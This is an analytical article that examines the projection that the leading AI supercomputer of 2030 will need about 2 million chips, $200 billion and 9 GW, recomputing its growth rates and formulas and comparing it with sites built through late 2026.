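# The projection that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts

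## The historical data behind the projection

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in April 2025, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues projected that if growth since 2019 continued, the world's leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would use about 2 million AI chips, cost about $200 billion in hardware and need about 9 gigawatts (GW) of power, roughly what nine nuclear reactors generate. The leading system at the time was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which had 200,000 chips, about $7 billion worth of hardware and a power requirement of around 300 megawatts (MW). The projection therefore implies ten times the chips and about thirty times the hardware cost and power in a little over five years.

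Researchers at Georgetown University, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Epoch AI (a research institute that collects data on AI development) measured how fast the largest AI supercomputers had grown and extrapolated those rates to 2030. The projection can therefore be no more reliable than the data on past machines.

### Terms and units

An AI chip is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. Examples include Google's TPU and NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100, three successive generations that dominate the data. Pilz and colleagues count a group of such chips as an AI supercomputer if it is on one contiguous campus, could support the training of large models, and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it started up, a threshold that rises as leading systems become more powerful.

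The campus rule was a compromise. Counting only single buildings would have missed systems that span neighbouring halls. A fixed radius of two or five miles would have required exact locations, which were often unavailable. A purely functional test (any set of chips able to train a model together) would have required network details that owners almost never publish. Under the campus rule, the projected 9 GW is the power that a single site would need, although companies have already trained some models across several sites.

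Computing performance is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A chip's performance depends on precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number, and is higher with fewer bits. AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers in the late 2010s and has since moved partly to 8-bit. "Trends in AI Supercomputers" fits its main trends to 16-bit performance, which 92% of the systems in its analysis support. It calculates each system's performance by multiplying the manufacturer's theoretical peak per chip by the number of chips. Real training runs reach well under half of that figure.

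To compare systems with different chips, researchers often convert performance into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply it. The result depends on the numerical precision used. Frontier, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, comes to 14,566 H100-equivalents when its 16-bit performance is divided by that of an H100, the method used in the projection. The public dataset lists it at 7,283 because Epoch AI divides a system's best performance at any common precision by the H100's 8-bit performance, and Frontier's chips are no faster at 8-bit precision than at 16-bit.

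The projection's 9 GW is facility power at peak load, which is higher than average consumption. Facility power is the electrical capacity that the computing hardware requires, called IT power, plus cooling and the losses from converting electricity to the right voltage. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE, and a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead.

### Why system size matters

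Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, has been one of the main drivers of AI progress. In *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024), Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI found that the training compute of the ten largest models at any given time had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. The pace has held since, with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (as of November 2026) both reporting growth of about five times a year.

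Training compute grew 4.2 times a year, while the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5 times a year. Ownership explains part of the gap. Companies trained nearly all the largest models, and the performance of the leading company-owned systems, each measured at its fastest precision, grew 3.0 times a year. Training runs also became longer, by about 1.4 times a year since 2020 on Epoch AI's estimate. Multiplying the growth in performance by the growth in training time gives 3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2, which matches the growth in training compute.

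Pilz and colleagues also checked the match directly by estimating the computing performance that the largest training runs required. They divided each run's total operations by its duration in seconds and assumed that chips worked at 40% of their peak. The required performance grew by a factor of 3.4 a year, compared with 3.0 for the company systems, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Throughout the period, the largest company system had about ten times the performance that the largest run required, which left ample capacity for experiments and for serving users.

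### Building the dataset

No complete register of AI supercomputers exists. The closest is the Top500, a ranking that dates from 1993. Participation is voluntary, however, and the test uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than AI work needs. Cloud companies have little reason to take part, because running the test occupies a machine that could be earning money. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022.

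The researchers therefore compiled their own list. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" over successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and added searches country by country. These returned more than 20,000 websites. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract system names and any chip counts from the text. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates, which they verified by hand, using an AI search service to find further sources on each.

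More data came from company announcements, Epoch AI's database of notable models and the Top500. The Top500 lists processor cores, not chips, so the authors divided the core counts by the number of cores per chip and tested this method on systems whose chip counts they already knew. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. An Epoch AI staff member rechecked more than 500 key entries, concentrating on outliers, most of the Chinese systems and machines that were very large for their time.

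This produced 825 entries. Pilz and colleagues removed 99 that fell outside the definition (85 of them were too small), 92 possible duplicates, 36 that were not clearly on one site, 15 whose existence was too doubtful and 113 that were still only plans. That left 470 systems, of which 389 had started up in 2019 or later. The growth rates behind the projection are based on only the 57 systems that started up between January 2019 and March 2025 and ranked in the top ten worldwide by 16-bit performance at the time.

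### The growth rates

The projection extends exponential trends fitted to these 57 systems. An exponential trend grows by the same factor each year, and the doubling times in the last column are calculated from those factors.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit FLOP/s) | 2.54× | 2.35–2.74 | 9 months |
| Number of chips | 1.60× | 1.45–1.78 | 18 months |
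| Performance per chip | 1.60× | 1.49–1.71 | 18 months |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | 1.92× | 1.76–2.11 | 13 months |
| Facility power | 1.95× | 1.77–2.15 | 12 months |
| Energy efficiency (FLOP/s per watt) | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43 | 28 months |

The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a fitted factor of 1.60 a year. Multiplying the two gives 2.56, close to the measured 2.54 for total performance, so about half the growth came from buying more chips and half from buying better ones. Performance per chip grew faster in these systems than in AI chips generally, which improved by a factor of 1.38 a year at 16-bit precision, probably because the builders of the largest systems buy the best chips on the market.

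Power's annual growth factor should likewise equal that of performance divided by that of efficiency. That gives 2.54 / 1.34 = 1.90, slightly below the fitted 1.95. A small mismatch is expected because some systems, such as China's Sunway OceanLight, lack a power figure and drop out of some of the trends. Dividing the growth in power and hardware cost by the growth in chip numbers shows that power per chip rose about 22% a year and hardware cost per chip about 20%, so chips became more expensive to buy and run as they improved.

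Two machines illustrate these rates. At the start of 2019, the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge, which had 27,648 V100 chips and needed 13 MW of power. Its hardware cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, and its performance was 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s. (A footnote in the paper gives 3.5 × 10^19, which is ten times too high, but the paper's table of leading systems has the correct value.) In March 2025, Colossus reached 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s, 57 times as much as Summit, with 7.2 times as many chips, each 7.9 times as fast.

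Growth of 57 times between January 2019 and March 2025 is about 1.9 times a year, well short of 2.54. The main reason for the gap is that Summit started up in 2018 and so is not among the 57 systems in the fit. Pilz and colleagues found several large machines from 2017 and 2018 that lie significantly above their trend, and they acknowledge that including earlier systems would probably lower the growth rate for chip numbers. They left those years out because they had searched them much less thoroughly, with roughly 80% fewer search terms. They also note that the early machines mainly served scientific research and may not be comparable with later ones. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the trend line starts from the systems that were new in 2019, most of which were small compared with Summit, the existing record holder.

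The fit also combines two groups of systems that grew at different rates. The performance of leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.69 a year, while that of leading government and university systems grew by about 1.9. Public bodies owned about 60% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019, but by 2025 companies owned about 80%.

### Power: the formula and a worked case

Owners had reported power figures for only 15% of the systems. For the other 85% the authors estimated peak facility power with a simple product:

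Power = chip power rating × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

The power rating is the manufacturer's figure for how much heat a chip's cooling must be able to remove at full load, which is 700 watts for an H100. The factor of 2.03 accounts for everything else in the computing hall, such as ordinary processors, storage and network switches, and comes from the specifications of an NVIDIA H100 server. The PUE of 1.10 for 2025 was estimated by applying the industry-wide trend to a 2023 figure of 1.14 for specialised AI facilities, taken from a US government-backed survey of data centres.

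Colossus has 200,000 chips at 700 watts each, so the chips alone need 140 MW. Multiplying by 2.03 gives an IT power of 284 MW, and multiplying that by 1.10 gives a facility power of about 313 MW, rounded to 300 in the paper. The chips account for less than half of the total.

The paper acknowledges that one overhead factor cannot suit every kind of chip and server. In support of its estimates, it gives a correlation of 0.97 between estimated and reported values where both exist. For Frontier, the formula gives 40.07 MW, against a reported 40 MW. But correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it would be unchanged if every estimate were 10% too high.

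The power estimates seem to have contained an error of about that size. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), which describes the current version of the dataset, cites the same NVIDIA server specifications but uses a factor of 1.82. With that factor, Colossus needs about 280 MW. A constant error like this does not affect the growth rate, because it scales every estimated system equally, but it shifts any projected level in gigawatts by the same proportion.

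### Hardware cost

The cost estimates have a similar structure, which the authors adapted from earlier work on training budgets by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*:

Hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The factor of 1.64 converts the price of bare chips into the price of complete servers, based on known prices for three older NVIDIA chips. The 1.23 adds the network between servers, which makes up about 19% of the total cost (1 / 0.81 = 1.23). The 0.85 is a 15% discount for bulk buyers. Together the three factors multiply the chip price by about 1.71. For Colossus, the estimate is $7 billion, or $35,000 per installed chip, which implies a price of roughly $20,000 for the chip itself. This estimate excludes the building, maintenance and electricity.

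The cost figures are much less certain than the power figures. Chip makers rarely publish wholesale prices, and Google does not sell its TPUs, so Pilz and colleagues inferred a price from comparable NVIDIA chips. Discounts are private and vary widely; Oak Ridge reportedly got nearly half off the chips for Summit. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the true cost is within a factor of about three of their figure in 90% of cases. For Colossus, that is a range of roughly $2 billion to $22 billion.

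Mixing published and calculated costs may also distort the cost trend. "Trends in AI Supercomputers" uses an owner's published cost where there is one and a formula otherwise. The published costs come mostly from public machines, which were prominent early in the period. For Frontier, Epoch AI lists a reported cost of $620 million in 2025 dollars and a calculated one of $967 million. If the formula also overestimates the cost of company systems, some of the apparent growth comes from the shift from published to calculated costs. The paper's explanation is that national laboratories get unusually large discounts, in which case the formula could be about right for companies. Too few companies have published their costs to settle the question.

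### What the dataset misses

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" estimates that its dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of early 2025. Coverage varies widely by chip and by company. The dataset includes 20–37% of the H100s and H200s that NVIDIA had produced, but under 4% of Google's TPUs. NVIDIA sells to many customers who like to announce new systems, whereas Google runs its own chips and has little to gain from describing them. The dataset includes about 43% of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's.

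Pilz and colleagues say the overall distribution across countries and sectors is still broadly representative. They could check this for China, where an outside estimate of total computing power implies that they captured 10–20%, as they did elsewhere. They decline to draw conclusions about individual companies or chip types.

The projection depends more on whether the dataset includes the largest machines than on its share of all capacity. The gaps probably do less harm than that share suggests, because companies that publish anything tend to publish their biggest systems. A check against the 25 largest known training runs found a confirmed or plausible system for about half of them. The other half included models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The estimated growth rate for the top ten can still be reasonable if the missing systems grew at about the same pace as the visible ones, but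 the dataset can't be used to test this for Google, whose largest TPU systems could well have belonged in the top ten.

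## How the 2030 figures are calculated and how far they can move

The 2030 figures come from a short calculation. Pilz and colleagues took the chip count, hardware cost and power requirement of Colossus in March 2025 and multiplied each by its yearly growth factor, once for every year to 2030:

Projected value = value for Colossus × (yearly growth factor)^(number of years)

The formula does not account for chip factories, power stations or company budgets. The paper calls the approach "simplistic" and suitable only for rough estimates. The values below are rounded.

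| Date | Performance (16-bit FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | AI chips | Facility power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Colossus) | 2 × 10^20 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | 5 × 10^20 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2027 | 1 × 10^21 | 1 million | 500,000 | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| June 2028 | 3 × 10^21 | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
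| June 2029 | 8 × 10^21 | 8 million | 1.3 million | 5 GW | $100 billion |
| June 2030 | 2 × 10^22 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

### The arithmetic

Compounding the 2025 values over five years reproduces the 2030 figures. The number of chips grows by a factor of 1.60^5 = 10.5, from 200,000 to 2.1 million. Hardware cost grows by a factor of 1.92^5 = 26.1, from $7 billion to $183 billion, which rounds to $200 billion. Power starts at 300 MW and reaches 8.5 GW with the fitted yearly factor of 1.95, or 9.6 GW with the rounded factor of 2.0 in the paper's discussion. The published 9 GW probably comes from the unrounded estimate of 313 MW for Colossus, since 313 MW × 1.95^5 = 8.8 GW. That starting value also reproduces the power figures for 2026 to 2029.

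March 2025 to June 2030 is five and a quarter years, however. The mismatch already appears in the June 2026 row. Fifteen months of growth would bring the chip count to 360,000, but the table has 300,000, which is one year's growth (320,000) rounded down. Over the full 5.25 years, the same rates give 2.4 million chips, $215 billion and 10 GW. Before rounding, the published figures are therefore lower than the projection's own growth rates imply, by about 11% for chips and 15% for cost and power.

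### Other growth rates

Compounding magnifies small differences in the growth rate. A yearly factor that is 10% higher gives a value 61% higher after five years, because 1.1^5 ≈ 1.61. Each row of the next table starts from Colossus and applies five years of growth, and only the growth factors differ. The factors come from Pilz and colleagues, except those in the last row, which are calculated from the specifications of Summit and Colossus.

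| Basis for the growth rates | Yearly factors (chips, cost, power) | Chips in 2030 | Hardware cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten by 16-bit performance | 1.60, 1.92, 1.95 | 2.1 million | $183 billion | 8.5 GW |
| Low end of the 90% intervals | 1.45, 1.76, 1.77 | 1.3 million | $118 billion | 5.2 GW |
| High end of the 90% intervals | 1.78, 2.11, 2.15 | 3.6 million | $293 billion | 13.8 GW |
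| Leading company-owned systems | 1.82, 2.06, 2.16 | 4.0 million | $260 billion | 14.1 GW |
| Top ten by fastest precision | 1.46, 1.76, 1.78 | 1.3 million | $118 billion | 5.4 GW |
| Summit (January 2019) to Colossus | 1.38, 1.78, 1.66 | 1.0 million | $125 billion | 3.8 GW |

The company rates are a good basis for the projection because the leading system of 2030 will almost certainly belong to a company. El Capitan, the largest known public system in early 2025, had 22% of Colossus's performance. Even the low end of the 90% interval for company power growth, a factor of 1.98 a year, gives 9.1 GW in 2030, so on this view the projected 9 GW is near the bottom of the plausible range. The objection is that companies started the period well behind the national laboratories, so part of their growth came from catching up, which can't continue now that they lead.

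Measuring from Summit to Colossus tracks the record itself, which is what the projection is about, and it includes Summit, a large early machine that the main fit leaves out. But it depends on only two systems, one of them a government machine for scientific research, and the record did not grow steadily between them. The leading system of June 2024, a Meta cluster, had about 25,000 chips, fewer than Summit, so measuring from Summit to that cluster would have shown no growth in chip numbers.

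The top-ten fit lies between these two results because it includes public machines, which grew more slowly than company ones, but excludes Summit. Without Summit, the fitted line starts lower and rises faster than a line connecting successive record holders.

The power projection depends on the numerical precision used to rank systems. If researchers rank them by their performance at the fastest of 32-, 16- and 8-bit precision, total performance grows by a factor of 2.55 a year, almost exactly the 16-bit rate, but more of that growth comes from better chips. Performance per chip grows by a factor of 1.77 a year and the number of chips by only 1.46, and the power projection falls to 5.4 GW. Among company systems, the choice of precision makes almost no difference to the growth in chips or power, so the discrepancy probably comes from the public systems in the dataset.

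Pilz and colleagues preferred 16-bit performance because 8-bit figures would overstate what some systems could do in practice. Some chips supported 8-bit arithmetic before developers commonly trained models with it. A forecast based on 8-bit figures would also assume that developers will keep moving to lower precision. Using 16-bit figures is sensible for performance, but the power forecast remains uncertain.

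Epoch AI later fitted the trend to 60 leading systems, using the lower server overhead, and found that power grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 2.1. Five years of growth at that rate from its 280 MW estimate for Colossus gives 6.9 GW, with a range of 4.0 to 11.4 GW. Adding the missing quarter-year raises the central figure to 8.1 GW. The corrections for overhead and elapsed time nearly cancel out, so 9 GW looks a little high but reasonable for this method.

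### Other starting points

The fitted trend determines only how fast the projected figures grow. Their level depends on Colossus, which had eight times the performance of the system that led nine months earlier. Applying the same growth rates instead to the Meta cluster of June 2024, which needed 40 MW and had about $900 million of hardware, gives about 410,000 chips, $45 billion and 2.2 GW for June 2030. No other change of method tested here changes the figures as much.

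Some of that jump reflects missing data. Epoch AI has since estimated that a Microsoft site used by OpenAI already had 95 MW of IT power in mid-2023, more than twice what the Meta cluster required. If that site counts as one system, it is a better starting point for June 2024. It would need about 106 MW including cooling and conversion losses, and growing that by a factor of 1.95 a year for six years gives 5.8 GW.

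In hindsight, Colossus looks like the better starting point for the projection. Starting from the Meta cluster, the method would have projected about 150 MW for June 2026, whereas Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site in November 2026 at about 1,037 MW of IT power. But someone making such a projection cannot know at the time whether the current leader is unusually far ahead or the first of many systems its size.

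Any error in the figures for Colossus also changes the 2030 figures by the same proportion. The estimate of Colossus's hardware cost could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Even if the growth rate is right, the 2030 cost could therefore be anywhere from about $60 billion to $550 billion, a wider range than the intervals for the growth rate give.

### What 2 million chips would mean

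Performance per chip grows 1.60-fold a year, so each chip in the 2030 system would be about ten times as fast as an H100 (1.60^5 = 10.5). Two million of them would match the 16-bit performance of about 20 million H100s. The system would have a hundred times the performance of Colossus with ten times as many chips.

Each chip would also cost more and need more power. Dividing the rounded totals by the number of chips gives 4.5 kilowatts (kW) and $100,000 per chip, up from 1.5 kW and $35,000 for Colossus. Without rounding, the fitted trends imply about 4 kW and $87,000. These amounts include each chip's share of the servers and network, and the power figure also includes cooling.

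A tenfold improvement in five years would be fast by past standards. AI chips in general have improved by a factor of 1.38 a year, which amounts to fivefold over five years. At that pace, 2 million chips would supply only about 10 million H100-equivalents, and reaching the projected performance would take 4 million chips.

The word "chip" is becoming less precise because manufacturers now combine several processors in one package. Epoch AI notes that it is unclear whether the 500,000 chips planned for a French campus are individual processors or packages that contain two. A projected chip count could therefore double or halve with no change in the machine. Counting in H100-equivalents avoids the problem, but the projection's 20 million H100-equivalents is a 16-bit figure and is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 8-bit figures for newer sites.

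Power per unit of performance is uncertain too. If performance grows by 2.54 times a year and energy efficiency by 1.34 times, the 2030 system needs 7.3 GW, less than the 8.5 GW from the power trend. An entry in Epoch AI's dataset implies higher efficiency. It lists the same 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s for a 5 GW campus planned in Abu Dhabi for 2030, though a note describes this as a very rough estimate based on the campus's power capacity and completion date.

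### A change in the trend itself

The 90% intervals cover uncertainty in the average growth rate estimated from the 57 systems, but not the possibility that growth speeds up or slows down after 2025. One reason to expect a slowdown is that larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to lead times. On the existing trend, a company such as OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. The estimate applies most directly to a company's total stock of computing hardware, so the largest single site may be delayed less.

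Even a moderate change in the growth rate would move the 2030 figures by more than the statistical uncertainty. When Epoch AI fitted a trend to record-setting sites since mid-2024 and planned sites, IT power grew by a factor of 2.3 a year up to 2026 and 1.5 a year afterwards. Over five years, the first rate multiplies power by 64 and the second by less than 8. Epoch AI considers the planned sites weak evidence of a slowdown, because there are only five of them and their schedules may change.

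The length of training runs could move the figures the other way. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if runs kept lengthening by 1.4 times a year, the largest would take 16 months by 2030. That is probably too long to be worthwhile. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argued in *The longest training run* that a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and will eventually overtake one who started too early. They concluded that runs were likely to stay under 14–15 months.

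Suppose that a training run must finish on a fixed date, and that better hardware and algorithms raise the output of each month of training at a continuous rate g. A run of length T has to use the technology available when it starts, so its total output is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI's more recent estimates are that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware price-performance by a factor of 1.35. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40 per year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, the longest runs would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

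If training runs stop getting longer, either training compute will grow more slowly or the systems will have to grow faster. Suppose runs stop getting longer in May 2027 and developers want to keep training compute on its previous path. By June 2030, they would need a system with 1.4^3.1 = 2.8 times the projected performance. That would take about 5.6 million of the projected chips and 25 GW.

Developers could spread a training run across several sites instead of putting all of this on one campus. They could also assign more of an existing system to a single run, since the largest runs have needed only about a tenth of the largest company system, but that would leave less capacity for experiments and for serving users.

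## What has been built since the projection

June 2026 is the first date in the projection that has passed. The leading site at the time was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. It exceeded the projected chip count, performance, power and hardware cost.

### How Epoch AI measures sites

Pilz and colleagues relied mostly on owners' announcements. Epoch AI has since built a second database, which follows construction through satellite images and permits. It launched with 13 American sites (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025) and by the end of November 2026 included 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval 30% to 79%), compared with 10–20% for the older dataset.

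The method works because AI chips give off so much heat that most large sites need cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. A model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into cooling capacity, and from that into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

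The overhead allows for heat from non-computing equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure.

Permits also show how many backup generators a site has, because diesel generators need air-quality approval. Sometimes the owner discloses the chips themselves, which allows a more reliable calculation:

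IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. To get facility power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for other owners, unless it has better evidence for a site.

About 80% of the time, an IT power estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. When analysts mistook the condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 GW.

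The two datasets also define a site differently. Epoch AI now groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. That could make some sites look larger than they would under the paper's campus rule.

### Colossus 2 and the June 2026 projection

The figures for Colossus 2 are unusually reliable because they come largely from a filing that SpaceX made before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) adds up three groups of chips from that filing: 110,000 GB200s, 110,000 GB300s and at least 220,000 more GB300s, about 440,000 in all. Satellite images of the cooling equipment and gas turbines support the estimate that all these chips had power by mid-June 2026.

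Epoch AI gives Colossus 2's IT power as 946 MW and its capital cost as $35.8 billion, but the projection uses facility power and hardware cost, so both figures need converting. Facility power is about 1.0 GW with the paper's PUE of 1.10, or 1.3 GW with Epoch AI's default of 1.4. Epoch AI originally assumed a capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion was hardware. At that share, hardware accounts for about $24 billion of the $35.8 billion. The number of H100-equivalents needs no conversion. The paper uses 16-bit performance and Epoch AI uses 8-bit, but the H100 and the newer NVIDIA chips at Colossus 2 all run twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so their performance relative to the H100 is the same at either precision.

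| Quantity | Projected for June 2026 | Colossus 2 in June 2026 | Projected for June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 300,000 | 440,000 | 500,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1.11 million | 1 million |
| Facility power | 600 MW | 1.0–1.3 GW | 1 GW |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | $24 billion | $25 billion |

Colossus 2 roughly matched the values projected for June 2027, a year early. Part of that lead comes from rounding and a missing quarter-year in the published values. On the unrounded trend, a site would reach Colossus 2's 440,000 chips around November 2026, its 1.11 million H100-equivalents around January 2027 and its $24 billion cost around February 2027. It would reach the same power capacity between January and May 2027, depending on the PUE. On that basis, Colossus 2 was five to eleven months ahead.

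The cost comparison adds little to the power comparison, because Epoch AI calculates cost by multiplying power by a fixed rate. That rate is now $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. Most of the drop from $44 billion comes from a change of unit, because $44 billion per gigawatt of server power equals $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power (44 / 1.14). Hardware's share of the cost is almost unchanged.

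At the start of June, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, was also above the projection, with an estimated 910 MW of IT power and 686,000 H100-equivalents, so the result does not depend on the exact day when Colossus 2 expanded. The figures for both sites describe total capacity, which can be split among many separate jobs, rather than a single training run. Three companies (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor) use Colossus 2.

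Colossus 2 has since grown, and in the last days of November 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate to 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The unrounded trend gives about 980,000 H100-equivalents for then, so the site was still about five months ahead of it. In September, Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that the company was heading for a total of nearly 1.44 million chips. If the chips added at Colossus 2 by late November were of the same kind as the earlier ones, they numbered about 140,000, less than a quarter of the planned 660,000.

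### Why the number of chips is a poor measure

Until that update, New Carlisle had the most power and Colossus 2 the most computing performance. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) lists 1,037 MW but 818,000 H100-equivalents, or about 790 per megawatt. Colossus 2 had about 1,180 per megawatt in June. New Carlisle's figure is lower because it mainly uses Trainium2, a chip designed by Amazon that is less energy-efficient than NVIDIA's latest chips.

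SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in October 2025 that New Carlisle's first seven buildings held nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI counts these as 300,000 H100-equivalents, so each chip has about 0.6 times the performance of an H100, compared with about 2.5 times for a chip at Colossus 2. New Carlisle had more chips in October 2025 than Colossus 2 had in June 2026, but only 27% of the performance.

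At the same ratio, New Carlisle's 686,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 would have required about 1.1 million chips. That is more than half of the 2 million projected for 2030, though the site had only about 3% of the projected performance. A future leading supercomputer could pass 2 million chips early if its chips are weak, or never reach that number if they are powerful enough.

Power can also be a misleading measure of computing capacity. In a November 2026 comparison, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site in Horinger, northern China, at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Horinger had about 170 MW of IT power, 18% of the 946 MW then listed for Colossus 2.

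### The newer growth rates

Using the new database, Epoch AI fitted a trend in June 2026 to ten records in computing performance since August 2024 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, a doubling every seven months. In September, it estimated from six records that IT power had grown 2.3 times a year (90% interval 1.9 to 2.7), a doubling every ten months. In the projection, performance grows 2.54 times a year and power 1.95 times.

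These results suggest that growth has sped up, but they don't establish it. To test the effect of measurement error, Epoch AI randomly shifted the dates and sizes of the sites and refitted the trends many times. Performance growth then ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, and power growth from 1.5 to 2.9 times. The older rates for performance and power each fall within the corresponding range.

The estimated growth rate for power is fragile because it rests on only six records. The first is a Google site with 237 MW in August 2024, and the last is Colossus 2 with 946 MW in June 2026. Growth between the two was 2.1 times a year, but if the Google estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4, the rate could be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.5. In two of the six records, New Carlisle beat its own earlier record, which is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Somewhat reassuringly, the rate is similar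 over a longer period, at 2.2 times a year from a 95 MW Microsoft site in mid-2023 to Colossus 2.

Later revisions can remove a record altogether. In the performance series, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio set a record with 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026 and was expected to reach a million by October. But in early October, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) listed only 536,000, less than New Carlisle already had in May.

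The trend has nevertheless held in one early check. The line fitted in June reaches about 1.46 million H100-equivalents at the end of November 2026, when Colossus 2 had 1.475 million. Epoch AI had expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, then at 1.1 million, until the second half of 2027.

### How earlier forecasts have held up

Comparisons with the later years of the projection depend on construction plans, and Epoch AI's forecasts from November 2025 show how much those plans can change. In them, it named five sites that would probably reach 1 GW of facility power during 2026. The dates in the last column come from converting Epoch AI's later IT power estimates with its default ratios.

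| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026 | Not by end of November (about 760 MW) |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Not by end of November (about 810 MW) |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 2026 |

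Three of the five were two to four months late, and two had not arrived. Epoch AI had called 1 GW borderline for Fayetteville from the start. Part of the shortfall at Prometheus comes from a change in which buildings are counted. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) notes that in April analysts removed five buildings used for Meta's ordinary services and a tent building. The same month, they moved the date for the last two buildings at Abilene from July to November, after a post by Oracle implied that much less of the site was running than they had thought. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) now lists Abilene at 824 MW of IT power.

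The performance forecast for Colossus 2 was more accurate. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents during 2026, and it passed that in November. The site passed 1 GW less than 16 months after land clearing began in February 2025. xAI had planned to take 12 months, and New Carlisle took about 25.

Some of the "reached" dates are forecasts whose dates have since passed. The database dates New Carlisle's latest expansion to 19 October 2026, but the most recent high-resolution image listed for the site is from June. Analysts estimated the date by assuming that a building starts up five months after its roof is finished, then adding four months in this case for unfinished cooling and testing. In its account of construction times, Epoch AI also cautions that companies define "operational" differently. Some mean that a building is drawing power, and others mean that its chips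 are online.

Plans for the largest sites have changed in size as well as date. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would reach 3.3 GW by late 2027, with four buildings. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) instead projects eleven buildings and 2,263 MW of IT power by May 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. Microsoft redesigned the campus, replacing the remaining large buildings with nine new ones, but the older estimate was also too high. It assumed about a gigawatt per building, and the first building, which opened in April 2026, has 369 MW of IT power.

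The schedule for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana has slipped, while its planned size has changed less. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the first phase in January 2028, and in September 2026 it still expected 1,676 MW of IT power by that date. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026), updated on 27 November, projects 1,117 MW at the end of 2028 and 2,064 MW a year later. The first three buildings were complete by September 2026. The new dates follow the schedule of the gas turbines that will power the campus.

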